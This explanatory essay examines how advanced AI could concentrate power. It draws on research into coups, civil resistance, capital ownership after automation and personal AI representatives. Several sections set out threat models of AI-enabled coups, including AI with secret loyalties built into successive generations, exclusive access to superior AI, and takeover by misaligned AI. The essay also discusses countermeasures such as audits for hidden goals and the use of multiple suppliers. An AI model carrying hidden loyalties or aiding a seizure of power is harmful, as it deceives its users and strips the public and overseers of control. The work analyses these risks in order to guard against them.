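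Tax receipts show how much a government depends on its citizens. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, and most of the rest came from people's earnings and spending. In Saudi Arabia, about 75% of government revenue comes from oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments that now rely on taxing people come to rely on revenue from AI companies, as Saudi Arabia relies on oil.

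## The case that obedient AI removes the need for other people's cooperation

An oil state can manage without most of its citizens' taxes, but its ruler still needs guards, officials and police, who could all refuse an order. Guards produce nothing that a government could tax, but a ruler may quickly lose power if they leave. In a Belfer Center interview, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth traces this idea to Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, who described rulers as relying on the obedience of people in several "pillars of support".

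Suppose a ruler orders 10,000 police officers to clear protesters from the capital, and the operation succeeds if at least 6,000 obey. If half refuse, the protesters stay. Now suppose that machines that always obey have replaced 7,000 of the officers. The ruler can clear the streets even if the remaining 3,000 all refuse. The officers lost the power to block the order once machines filled 6,000 posts, when 40% of the force was still human.

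The less obedient the machines are, the more the officers' refusal matters. If one in five of the 7,000 machines ignored the order, only 5,600 would turn up, and the ruler would also need at least 400 humans.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power. They argue that a ruler with enough AI could ignore civil disobedience and later replace even the people who had supported the coup.

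### Why plotters have needed accomplices

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing Power* (2014), and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. Officers in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They mostly joined the side they expected to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers.

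Suppose an officer gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 90 by joining one that fails, and neither gains nor loses by staying in barracks. Joining makes sense only if the coup is more than 90% likely to succeed. Its success depends on the other officers, who are all making the same calculation. A plotter therefore has to convince many people at once that the coup has already won. This is very hard in a mature democracy, because soldiers are loyal to its institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

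The failed Soviet coup of 1991 shows how a plot can collapse when its leaders doubt their own troops, a doubt they wouldn't have if the troops were obedient machines. In Singh's account, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

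Singh's findings also show that this check is unreliable. Officers who back the likely winner will help an unpopular plot succeed if it looks strong enough. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports Singh's finding that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. In the 1970s there were about a dozen attempts a year worldwide, and roughly half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. The independence that lets soldiers refuse a president's orders also lets them overthrow the president. An army of machines that obeyed only the elected government would end coups by rebellious officers, but the greater danger would come from whoever was entitled to give the machines orders.

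In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) accepts the coordination theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody whose support mattered could keep backing it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station and announced their victory, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

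If Orbach is right, people's cooperation has protected governments in more ways than Singh allows. Soldiers can revere an emperor or hesitate to drive over their neighbours, but machines would do neither unless somebody had trained them to.

### When soldiers refuse to stop a protest

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examined soldiers' refusals during mass protests. It compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. When a regime responded with violence, large-scale defections from its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

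The same two researchers later produced a much larger estimate. *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (Nepstad, 2016) cites their 2011 finding that regime change is 46 times more likely if the military defects. Neither figure can be a multiple of a probability, since a campaign with a 25% chance of winning can't become 4.4 times likelier to win, let alone 46. They make more sense as multiples of the odds, which for that campaign are one to three. Multiplying these odds by 4.4 raises the chance of winning to about 60%, and multiplying them by 46 raises it to about 94%. Because the estimates are so far apart, they are better evidence that defection helps a campaign than of how much it helps.

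Even the direction of causation is somewhat uncertain, because soldiers may defect when they see that a campaign is about to win. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research in which security forces base their decisions partly on which side they expect to win, much as Singh's officers do. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only in its peak year, so they call their causal claims tentative. Their data also leave out movements that governments crushed at the start.

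Large-scale defections by security forces occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones, so nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without them. But the measure doesn't count civil servants who changed sides, and Stephan and Chenoweth think that civilian defections may have been enough in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count soldiers as defectors if they desert or simply stand by when told to repress a protest.

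Peaceful protest may make such refusals more likely, because it is harder to shoot at people who aren't shooting back. Stephan and Chenoweth expected to find this effect but didn't. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the earlier evidence "limited and mixed" and blame measures that lump together different kinds of disloyalty. When they separate these kinds, they find that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to cause large-scale shifts in loyalty, but only of certain kinds.

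### Forces that are loyal to one person

No ruler has yet had an army of obedient machines, but some dictators have come closer than others by filling their security forces with relatives and personal loyalists. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, measured how far dictators did this between 1946 and 2010. They looked at whether a dictator created a loyal paramilitary force, controlled the security services directly, chose the top officers personally, and promoted or purged officers based on loyalty.

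Major nonviolent uprisings began in 3.8% of the years in the data. A one-standard-deviation increase in personal control lowered this risk by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, more than a third of the average. People who expect troops to shoot protesters tend to stay home. When uprisings did occur, personally loyal forces repressed them more harshly, especially in the first year.

The same increase in personal control also lowered the yearly chance of a democratic transition by 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The average chance was only about 2%, so the estimate can't apply to every regime, but it suggests a large effect.

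Chin and colleagues explain soldiers' loyalty by what they can expect if the ruler falls. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein set up a special guard under his younger son and recruited it from loyal tribes and his home region. These men had little to hope for under any other government, so they fought to keep him in power. But favouring some units creates resentment in others. In Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011, the security forces split, and the uprisings led to stalemate or civil war.

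A ruler with AI forces could avoid this problem. Machines don't have careers to protect or grudges against better-paid units, so every unit could be as loyal as the special guard. Chin and colleagues' comparison is imperfect because a dictator who promotes loyalists probably does other things to prevent protest, but the results held up when they allowed for many other factors.

### Three ways to do without accomplices

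*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three developments that could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without much human help. The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and can also control robots.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, since many people will want military and government systems to follow the law. But leaders have legitimate authority and reasons to demand obedience. During a crisis, an army might rush to adopt machines trained to obey both the law and the head of state before anyone has decided which comes first.

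The second is AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve its users while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company could have each generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next, until governments and armies were using them. The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have much more capable AI than everyone else.

Davidson has compared this danger with the more familiar fear that a misaligned, power-seeking AI will take over for itself. Both begin with people building superhuman AI, but in the danger Davidson describes, the AI takes over on behalf of a small group that controls it. Alignment would prevent only a takeover by misaligned AI, though many of the same precautions would help in both cases, such as checking AI systems for hidden goals and monitoring what they do.

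Davidson estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a rough personal judgement about technology that doesn't fully exist, so the reasoning behind it deserves more weight than the number.

### Whether the many could still stop the few

Christiano's majority backstop depends on engineers who can cut off a dangerous minority's electricity, or police who can seize its computers. If the minority's machines run the power stations and guard the computers, the majority has no obvious way to do either. The outcome then depends on who commands the machines. A majority with its own machines could still fight back, but one that had relied on the army for protection would be helpless if the army followed a single person.

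An optimist can reply that the majority would never let a tiny group take control. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that almost everyone would lose if this happened, including most people who are powerful today, since they could lose out to their rivals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly argue that powerful people who don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power all have reason to support rules against it.

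This reasoning works best early on, before anyone has a lead. Suppose 20 equally strong leaders each value sole rule at 10, their present position at 1 and defeat at 0. Each has a 5% chance of winning a struggle for sole rule, so the struggle is worth 0.5 to each of them and they all prefer a ban. If one of them later gains a lead and has a 30% chance, the struggle is worth 3 to that leader, who now has a reason to break the ban. The other 19 still want to enforce it, but they have to notice the lead and act before it grows.

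Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that AI could make it harder for people to understand what was happening, while the leading groups used their own AI to shape opinion and make deals. Hadshar also doubts that powerful people will suddenly become sensible when they see how bad the outcome could be, because they haven't done so before.

Still, the rules could be useful without stopping the most determined plotter. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing those opportunities could prevent most attempts.

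### A lead that others can't copy

A seizure of power violates the premise that others can copy a successful strategy. A president may be able to command an army because of the office, and a company with the same wealth can't copy that. Others may also not learn of the plan until it has succeeded. And a country has only one government, so the first group to seize it can prevent the others from trying.

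Speed makes copying harder still. If a company's AI does research at 20 times the normal pace, a rival six months behind would need ten years at the normal pace to reach the company's current position. The rival could close the gap with equally fast AI, but only if it gets that AI before the leader uses its advantage. A secret loyalty is worse than a delay, because a group whose AI secretly works for someone else may believe it is copying a rival's strategy when it is helping that rival.

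If several rivals have similar AI, however, they can block one another. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could take control through hidden loyalties. It also recommends giving auditors, legislators from all major parties and other independent groups access to powerful systems, or at least letting them monitor those systems where wide access would be dangerous. A single national AI project might improve security and slow a race, but nobody would be able to check its work.

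Rival suppliers can guard against a seizure of power only if they are independent. Five suppliers offer little protection if they all use one company's AI to design their machines. The gap between the rivals also has to stay small, and they have to prefer blocking a seizure to joining it. If five companies agree to divide power among themselves, each may protect its own share while everyone else loses theirs.

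Hadshar warns that some remedies only change who ends up in charge. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Audits that remove hidden loyalties from AI systems could also remove a company's means of disabling those systems if a government misused them. The best remedies would restrain both companies and governments, so Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

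### Checks that nobody designed

One limit on power, older than any constitution, is that large projects need many people willing to help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Hadshar thinks this need has restricted how extreme a large project can be. With AI, a small group could carry out a plan that most people would find abhorrent.

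Hadshar argues that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not carry over to AI. By 2026, some people working on the problem went further and argued that societies had inherited the need for many people's cooperation rather than designing it, so they would have to create a replacement deliberately. No law requires a president to persuade thousands of soldiers before taking over the legislature, because such a law was never needed, so a country could lose this protection without repealing any law.

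Even the protections that people designed depend on the need for cooperation. Democracies rely on a widely shared sense of who the legitimate government is, on professional standards among officers and officials, and on many separate offices that can block a decision. These protections work because a would-be ruler needs the cooperation of many people who care about upholding them. An electoral commission staffed by obedient AI could keep its name and legal powers but never contradict the president.

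The argument shows that existing checks may fail, but new ones might still work. People designed secret ballots and independent courts when they saw a need for them. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests replacements that would keep humans involved where it matters most. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Large operations could require several people's approval. Governments could also forbid the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers would respond to a human uprising.

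These rules would make an army slower or less efficient, so a government that feared a war might drop them. They would be easiest to adopt before the machines arrived, when the people whose role they protect could still refuse to cooperate.

### AI that puts the law above its operator

Another answer is to build AI systems that obey their operators' lawful orders but refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Such a system might be a better safeguard than a human soldier. The officers in Singh's account joined the side they expected to win, whereas an AI trained to follow the law could refuse without first guessing what everyone else would do.

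Building AI to refuse illegal orders requires an operator to accept that it will sometimes disobey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that military AI in 2025 was built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Commanders may not trust a machine to decide which orders are legal, especially during a war. Someone also has to make sure a leader can't secretly retrain the system or use a version without the safeguards.

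The law may be unclear. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each accuse the other of breaking it, and a leader could use AI to prepare a convincing legal case for taking over. Some dangerous acts may be legal. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of building secret loyalties into an AI system, which would need a separate prohibition. A leader could also weaken the courts and the press gradually, through laws passed by a loyal legislature.

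Somebody therefore has to decide what the rules mean. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote them, those people gain enormous power, because they may have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't have this power today, because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to run the government and write the laws. If the AI interprets the rules for itself, it may accept a loophole that any sensible person would reject.

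Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't choose one of these methods, but their firmest advice is to search for strange and controversial cases in advance and test AI systems on as many as possible. Such testing matters more for AI systems than for soldiers, because copies of the same system are likely to make the same mistake. A false legal argument may fool all 10,000 copies of an AI, while some in a group of 10,000 human officers will usually see through it.

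## Whether owning capital would preserve influence without work

Even if nobody stages a coup, people who no longer work need another source of influence. Defenders of the share-preservation claim think property can provide it. A shareholder collects dividends and votes on who runs the company whether or not she has a job. Some critics answer that owners would slowly lose control of what they own. Others accept that owners would do well but point out that most people own very little.

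### The case that owners would stay in charge

Greenblatt's shareholder, who votes down any company structure that would strip her of control, doesn't need to follow the company's daily business, and most shareholders today don't. In the debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors admitted to knowing little about what the companies they held shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their firms. A critic of the paper agreed but said people are happy to buy shares anyway, because what companies do isn't far from what their shareholders want. The critic expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders, so a shareholder who wanted to fund art or fill the world with happy lizards could probably still do so.

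Christiano's reply to Critch supports the same view. He argued that owners who pay for human comforts would hardly fall behind those who reinvest everything. He thought this held even over cosmic timescales, and cited Carl Shulman's work on the question. He saw more danger in a race to claim space while property rights were insecure, or in a war between blocs that saved at different rates. His argument is strongest if property is secure and owners earn roughly the same returns as everyone else.

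AI might equalise those returns. The blog Astral Codex Ten sets out the argument that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth stays about the same however fast the economy grows. This is the share-preservation claim applied to money. The argument is compatible with a burst of inequality just before full automation, when shares in AI companies might soar and create a class of people who then stay rich forever.

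### Why landowners lost their lead

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that humans would stay in charge even if they owned everything at the start. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investments, so landowners should have been ideally placed to profit. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries peacefully.

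The old landowning families were overtaken partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned far more than fields and could expand much faster, so people who started with little became richer than the landowners. Owners today might likewise hold houses and shares in established firms when the best assets are computing power, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet.

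A cautious investor can't buy a little of everything through an index fund. Such a fund holds shares in a large group of listed companies but doesn't include every startup, and new firms capture most of the growth in a technological revolution. Many early industrialists bought one mine or factory with a small loan and expanded using the profits, so outsiders had no chance to invest. Landlords knew what rent a farmer could afford but not what a factory on the same land would earn, so the factory owner could keep much of the gain.

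Millidge calls this leakage and thinks that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. If they captured exactly half each time the economy doubled, and newcomers got the rest, the original owners' share of all wealth would fall from 100% to 75% after one doubling. It would fall to about 24% after five, because they would also share later gains with earlier newcomers. They would still have more than seven times their starting wealth, since the economy would be 32 times larger. If existing owners captured 99% of new wealth, the original owners would hold about 97.5% of all wealth after five doublings. Their share therefore depends heavily on the rate of leakage, and Millidge's figure is a guess.

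Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether old aristocracies had kept their wealth. Some pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. One reader cited an estimate of three or four million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe, about 2% of the population, and doubted that a similar proportion still lives on rents. A count of what happened to landowning families would help, especially if it separated those who invested badly from those who lost their land to revolution or reform, because only the first group supports Millidge's argument about returns.

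Another reader made a stronger objection. Some of the newcomers Millidge fears are AI agents that own property and keep what they earn. The reader argued that if people had aligned and competitive AI, they would keep most of the capital. They would be like aristocrats who owned half the capital in 1800, if those aristocrats had also had half the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

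Alignment would keep humanity's wealth from shifting to AI, but passive savers could still become poorer relative to other people. Founders and managers would also have aligned AI, and their wealth could grow faster than that of a pensioner with an index fund.

### How a gap in returns adds up

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One runs AI companies, and its wealth grows by 8% a year. The other has ordinary savings that grow by 5%. After 30 years, the first group has about 10.1 times its original wealth and the second has 4.3 times, so the second group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 30%. Its share falls to 16% after 60 years and 6% after a century, even though its wealth has grown throughout and nobody has taken any of it.

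If the gap closed after ten years, the slower group would keep 43%. The dispute is therefore partly about how long passive owners would earn less than active ones.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think the gap could last, because large investors can pay for better managers and invest in private firms. The largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and larger endowments earned higher returns. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has also grown, from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because more companies now depend on secret technology, which small investors can't evaluate.

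Even with equally good advice, small savers would earn lower returns if the best investment is a company that won't take their money. AI could narrow this gap by valuing such companies or pooling small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would disappear.

### Money that can buy talent

Rudolf Laine, a co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, is less worried about newcomers overtaking the rich. His essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), which he later reworked for that series, contains the argument that AI would let money buy talent. His example of how badly money does this today is Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion in 2000 but whose rocket company, Blue Origin, fell far behind SpaceX. (One reader objected that SpaceX had never been the poorer company.)

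If investors could buy AI talent, a venture capital fund might start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for human founders. Poor outsiders with rare skills did much to dilute the old landowners' share of wealth, but with AI those skills would no longer be rare.

Millidge and Laine could both be right, at different times. While only a few people know how to build successful AI companies, founders may gain on passive investors. Once AI can do a founder's job, whoever owns the most at that point may stay ahead. Trammell and Patel similarly note that new fortunes made by entrepreneurs will stop displacing old ones once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital". In that case, a family with few assets would fall behind during the transition and have no way to catch up afterward.

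In Laine's best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody can move up in society. Material comfort might be easy to provide, since he calculates that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer, 1% of their wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. He later stressed that he was less worried about inequality than about powerful institutions losing their reasons to care about people, much as governments in oil states have.

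People's relative wealth might still change, since those who save more would slowly gain on those who spend. But Trammell and Patel expect this to widen the gap between rich and poor. They think the world would eventually belong to people who started out richest, saved nearly everything and took the right amount of risk.

### What the poorer half would live on

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the speakers find it remarkable that wages still make up about 60% of income despite the automation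 since the Industrial Revolution.

This protection would end if robots could use the tools themselves. Owners could then keep adding machines without running out of workers to use them, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If wages vanished and everyone earned the same rate of return on their wealth, income would become as unequal as wealth.

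These figures limit what the poorer half could receive. Its share of wealth would be largest if, out of every 1,000 people, 250 owned nothing, a handful owned two thirds of all wealth, and the rest split the remaining third equally. The poorer half would then own a ninth of all wealth, or 11%. Real wealth is less evenly spread across the middle, so the true share is lower. If wealth follows a lognormal curve, which economists often use for incomes and fortunes, the poorer half owns about 5%. The same kind of curve gives it about 22% of today's income, so losing all wages would cut its share of income by roughly three quarters.

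Even 5% may be too high, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Those homes wouldn't help build or run robots, so they would probably gain much less value than company shares. But share ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Together, these figures mean that the half of the population with the fewest shares owns at most 2.4% of the total. If shares were the only source of income, this half would receive at most 2.4% of all income.

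In an economy ten times larger, 5% of income would be worth more than twice what 22% is worth now. The poorer half could live better than now while losing most of the influence that money gives it.

The same thing could happen between countries. Poor countries have been catching up by giving their workers better machines and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once workers add little to production, which would leave each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it already had.

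### Whether wages would vanish

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht says he thinks Trammell and Patel jump too quickly to an economy without wages. He sees two ways to get there. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task worth giving to a human. Or people could keep some useful tasks while capital grew without limit, until wages were a negligible part of income.

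Capital grows without limit only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Suppose AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want a return of 3%. A new machine must then earn 33% of its price each year, no matter how many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes workers easier to replace, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner. If returns fall below the required level, capital stops growing and workers keep some share of income.

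Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80%. Most people could then lose a lot of economic influence even if wages didn't disappear. If capital's share rose from 40% to 70%, and the poorer half kept the same shares of wages and of capital income as before, its share of total income would fall from 22% to about 14%.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell replies that every standard model of automation predicts a labour share near zero if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will earn more in total than workers, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians. But people may still prefer human company or human-made things, and Albrecht counts the demand for human services among the questions he can't answer.

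### Who enforces ownership

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. Jan Kulveit thinks secure property is one of them. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company, and that the right has value because the state can monitor people and has the force and will to enforce it. He cites Trammell and Patel's essay as an example of economists taking too much for granted, and puts the chance that its central assumptions hold at about 1%.

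One reader answered that many predictions, such as a shrinking labour share, don't depend on the assumptions Kulveit criticises. This is a fair defence of the economics, but it doesn't show that dividends would preserve an owner's influence, because a government with obedient police could stop the payments.

Property also needs political support. One of Millidge's critics noted that even if humans owned all the capital, most of them would consider its distribution grossly unfair and try to change it. People who own almost nothing have little reason to defend the property rights of the rich. The rich might then have to rely on the state's machines for protection, and whoever commanded those machines would have power over the rich too.

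A co-author of *AI 2027* defended the idea that property would survive in the discussion under *On Owning Galaxies*. He thinks AI companies may succeed in building AI that follows its published rules, which would require it to serve users, obey the law and defer to some kind of board. He also argues that the politicians and executives in charge are rich and like the present order, and that nobody else would have time to replace it during a rapid transition. But even in his scenario, the richest tycoon ranks below the small group who control the AI.

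Other participants thought the head of an AI company could take over that group by appointing loyal people. The co-author wanted evidence that such a leader could even keep the company's alignment researchers from quitting and founding competitors.

Ordinary shareholders face the less dramatic problem of supervising the companies they own. Millidge notes that someone who owns a little of every company has neither the time nor much incentive to supervise any of them, while managers know their own company well and care a great deal about it. AI advisers could do much of the supervising, which is roughly what Greenblatt has in mind. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling rapidly, while the cost of checking its work depends on scarce human time. Using one AI to check another can create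 false confidence if both have the same blind spots. A shareholder could then receive all her dividends without knowing whether the company was acting in her interest.

### Spreading ownership while votes still count

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would also tax large inheritances and supplement small ones with public money. The capital tax has to be global because capital can move. If returns are 5% a year, investors who send all new investment to a low-tax country need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one, but if returns are 100%, they need at most a year. A tax haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

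Albrecht thinks that even a perfectly coordinated tax would hurt workers. Savers who expected lower returns would spend their money instead, so firms would have fewer machines and wages would fall. This is a serious objection while most people still earn wages, but it would no longer apply once wages are gone, because the tax would then slow growth without reducing anyone's pay.

Albrecht also mentions taxes on consumption or on land, which investors can't move abroad. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so taxing them can't do much to reduce inequality. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would give everyone an income but would let ownership of capital become ever more concentrated.

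Another approach is to give people the capital itself. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives people money, but they can influence companies only through the politicians they elect. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, votes them and collects dividends even if the company relocates. Under universal basic capital, citizens own and vote the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them.

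Trammell and Ho consider giving each citizen a switch that could turn off some valuable equipment. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous. But it would restore something like the power to strike, which dividends and a basic income cannot do.

Suppose wages have vanished and a public fund owns 20% of all capital, while the poorer half owns 5% of the rest. If the fund pays everyone equally, the poorer half gets 10% of all income from the fund and 4% from its own savings, or 14% in total. The fund would have to own about 38% of all capital to bring that share back to 22%, far more than a token payment to each newborn would provide.

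A fund of that size protects citizens only while they control the government that runs it. Assets that citizens own directly are harder for politicians to redirect, but ownership still depends on courts and police. Laine therefore wants people to secure guarantees while they still have leverage. He notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, so most people would have to rely on governments they can't vote out.

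### What evidence could settle the dispute

Economists can start testing some of these claims before machines do all the work by tracking whether ordinary savers' index funds keep up with the growth of total wealth, including private startups, through years of rapid automation. If they do, Millidge's fear about passive owners will look much weaker. If the funds fall steadily behind, good AI advice will not be enough to preserve people's shares of wealth.

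To judge whether owners are in control, researchers would need to know more than their returns. They would also need to know who holds the voting shares in the leading AI companies, and whether outside shareholders can dismiss managers or change what the AI is trained to do. Investors who lose every important vote have little say over how AI develops, even if they get rich.

The hardest problem is political. While a large democracy still depended on its citizens' work, it would have to acquire a substantial stake in AI companies for them or learn to tax mobile capital effectively. If it waited for wages to collapse, the need for such a policy would be clearer, but voters would have lost much of the leverage they needed to get it.

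## Whether personal AI representatives could match those of companies and states

Citizens who wanted a stake in AI companies would have to win it from governments and firms with far better lawyers and lobbyists than most people can afford. One proposed remedy is to give everyone an AI representative that invests, bargains and argues for its user as skilfully as an expensive professional. It would have to match the AI that companies and states use.

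### The case for a representative for everyone

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) lists representatives among his three favourite remedies, though he calls the list quick guesses. Besides giving the warnings he expects from an adviser, a representative could invest its user's savings as competitively as anyone else's and point out when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards. Greenblatt thinks this would solve most of the problem if everyone had a representative while they still had power to use.

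Greenblatt also proposes a rule he calls mandatory interoperability, which would make representatives easier to trust by requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models in depth. Those firms could compete to offer the version that served its users most faithfully, and no company would have to publish its model. Users who suspected that a company's own assistant favoured the company could switch to one of these versions. He would keep tight limits on help with biological weapons. He also wants the public to know more about what AI can do, partly through more frequent model releases. These releases would narrow the gap between people's representatives and the models that companies use internally.

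*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit co-wrote, had similarly recommended AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people and can keep up with the competition that is replacing human workers. But four days after Greenblatt's post, Kulveit (2025) argued in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that representatives would help only a little.

### Kulveit's objection

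As a rough picture of the world today, Kulveit supposes that individual people account for 60% of strategic agency, companies for 20% and states for 20%. If every person then got a loyal AI and companies and states got nothing, people would gain at the expense of companies and states. But Kulveit finds it strange to expect that individuals would get loyal AIs while the leading AI companies and the American government would not.

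If companies and states get representatives, theirs will probably be stronger, because they can spend more on computing power. How much stronger determines the effect on people's share of total agency. If AI multiplied everyone's agency by ten, people would keep their 60%. If it multiplied people's agency by ten but companies' and states' by a hundred, people's share would fall to 13%, even though each person could do far more than before.

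Rich organisations already hire better lawyers than their opponents, but Kulveit argues that this advantage is currently limited because both sides think with human brains. However much a company spends on a lawsuit, it can't hire a lawyer much cleverer than the best human, and a talented opponent may outwit that lawyer. AI removes this limit, since a company can pay for a bigger model and run it for longer. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to the best corporate one.

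He also thinks companies have more to gain from the change. A company's thinking is spread across many people, who lose information and delay decisions, and AI could do that thinking in one place. A person's brain already does a good job of being that person, so individuals have less to gain.

Kulveit thinks companies would coordinate better than individuals even if their AIs were only more numerous than personal ones, not cleverer. Suppose a company adds a hidden charge that costs each of a million customers $50, and a lawsuit to recover the money would cost $500,000. No customer's AI would sue for its user alone. The customers' AIs could quickly agree to pay a dollar each if at least half of them joined. But each customer would do better if the others paid and she got her refund anyway, so some AIs might hold back. Other customers might prefer a change in the company's privacy rules to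 a refund. The company's AIs don't face these problems because they all have the same client.

One reader replied that personal AIs could still coordinate much better than human negotiators, at least for people who share values. In the example, the customers could agree that only those who paid would share the refund, which removes the reason not to contribute. This works for money that a court can divide, but not for a law or a clean river, which benefits people whether or not they contributed.

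Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. He would still rather have AI representatives than live in a world where only companies and states had them. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how a gap in intelligence affects the deals two sides reach. His own group had to cut back its experiments for lack of money.

### Experiments with unequal negotiators

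Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Automated but Risky Game*, in which nine AI models haggled over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. Every model played both roles against every other model, with up to 30 rounds of offers.

When a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6%. When the seller was the much weaker GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 17%, and the average payment was 14% lower. Weak models buying from a strong seller paid up to about 2% more. These comparisons are based on only 39 cases that every pair of models completed.

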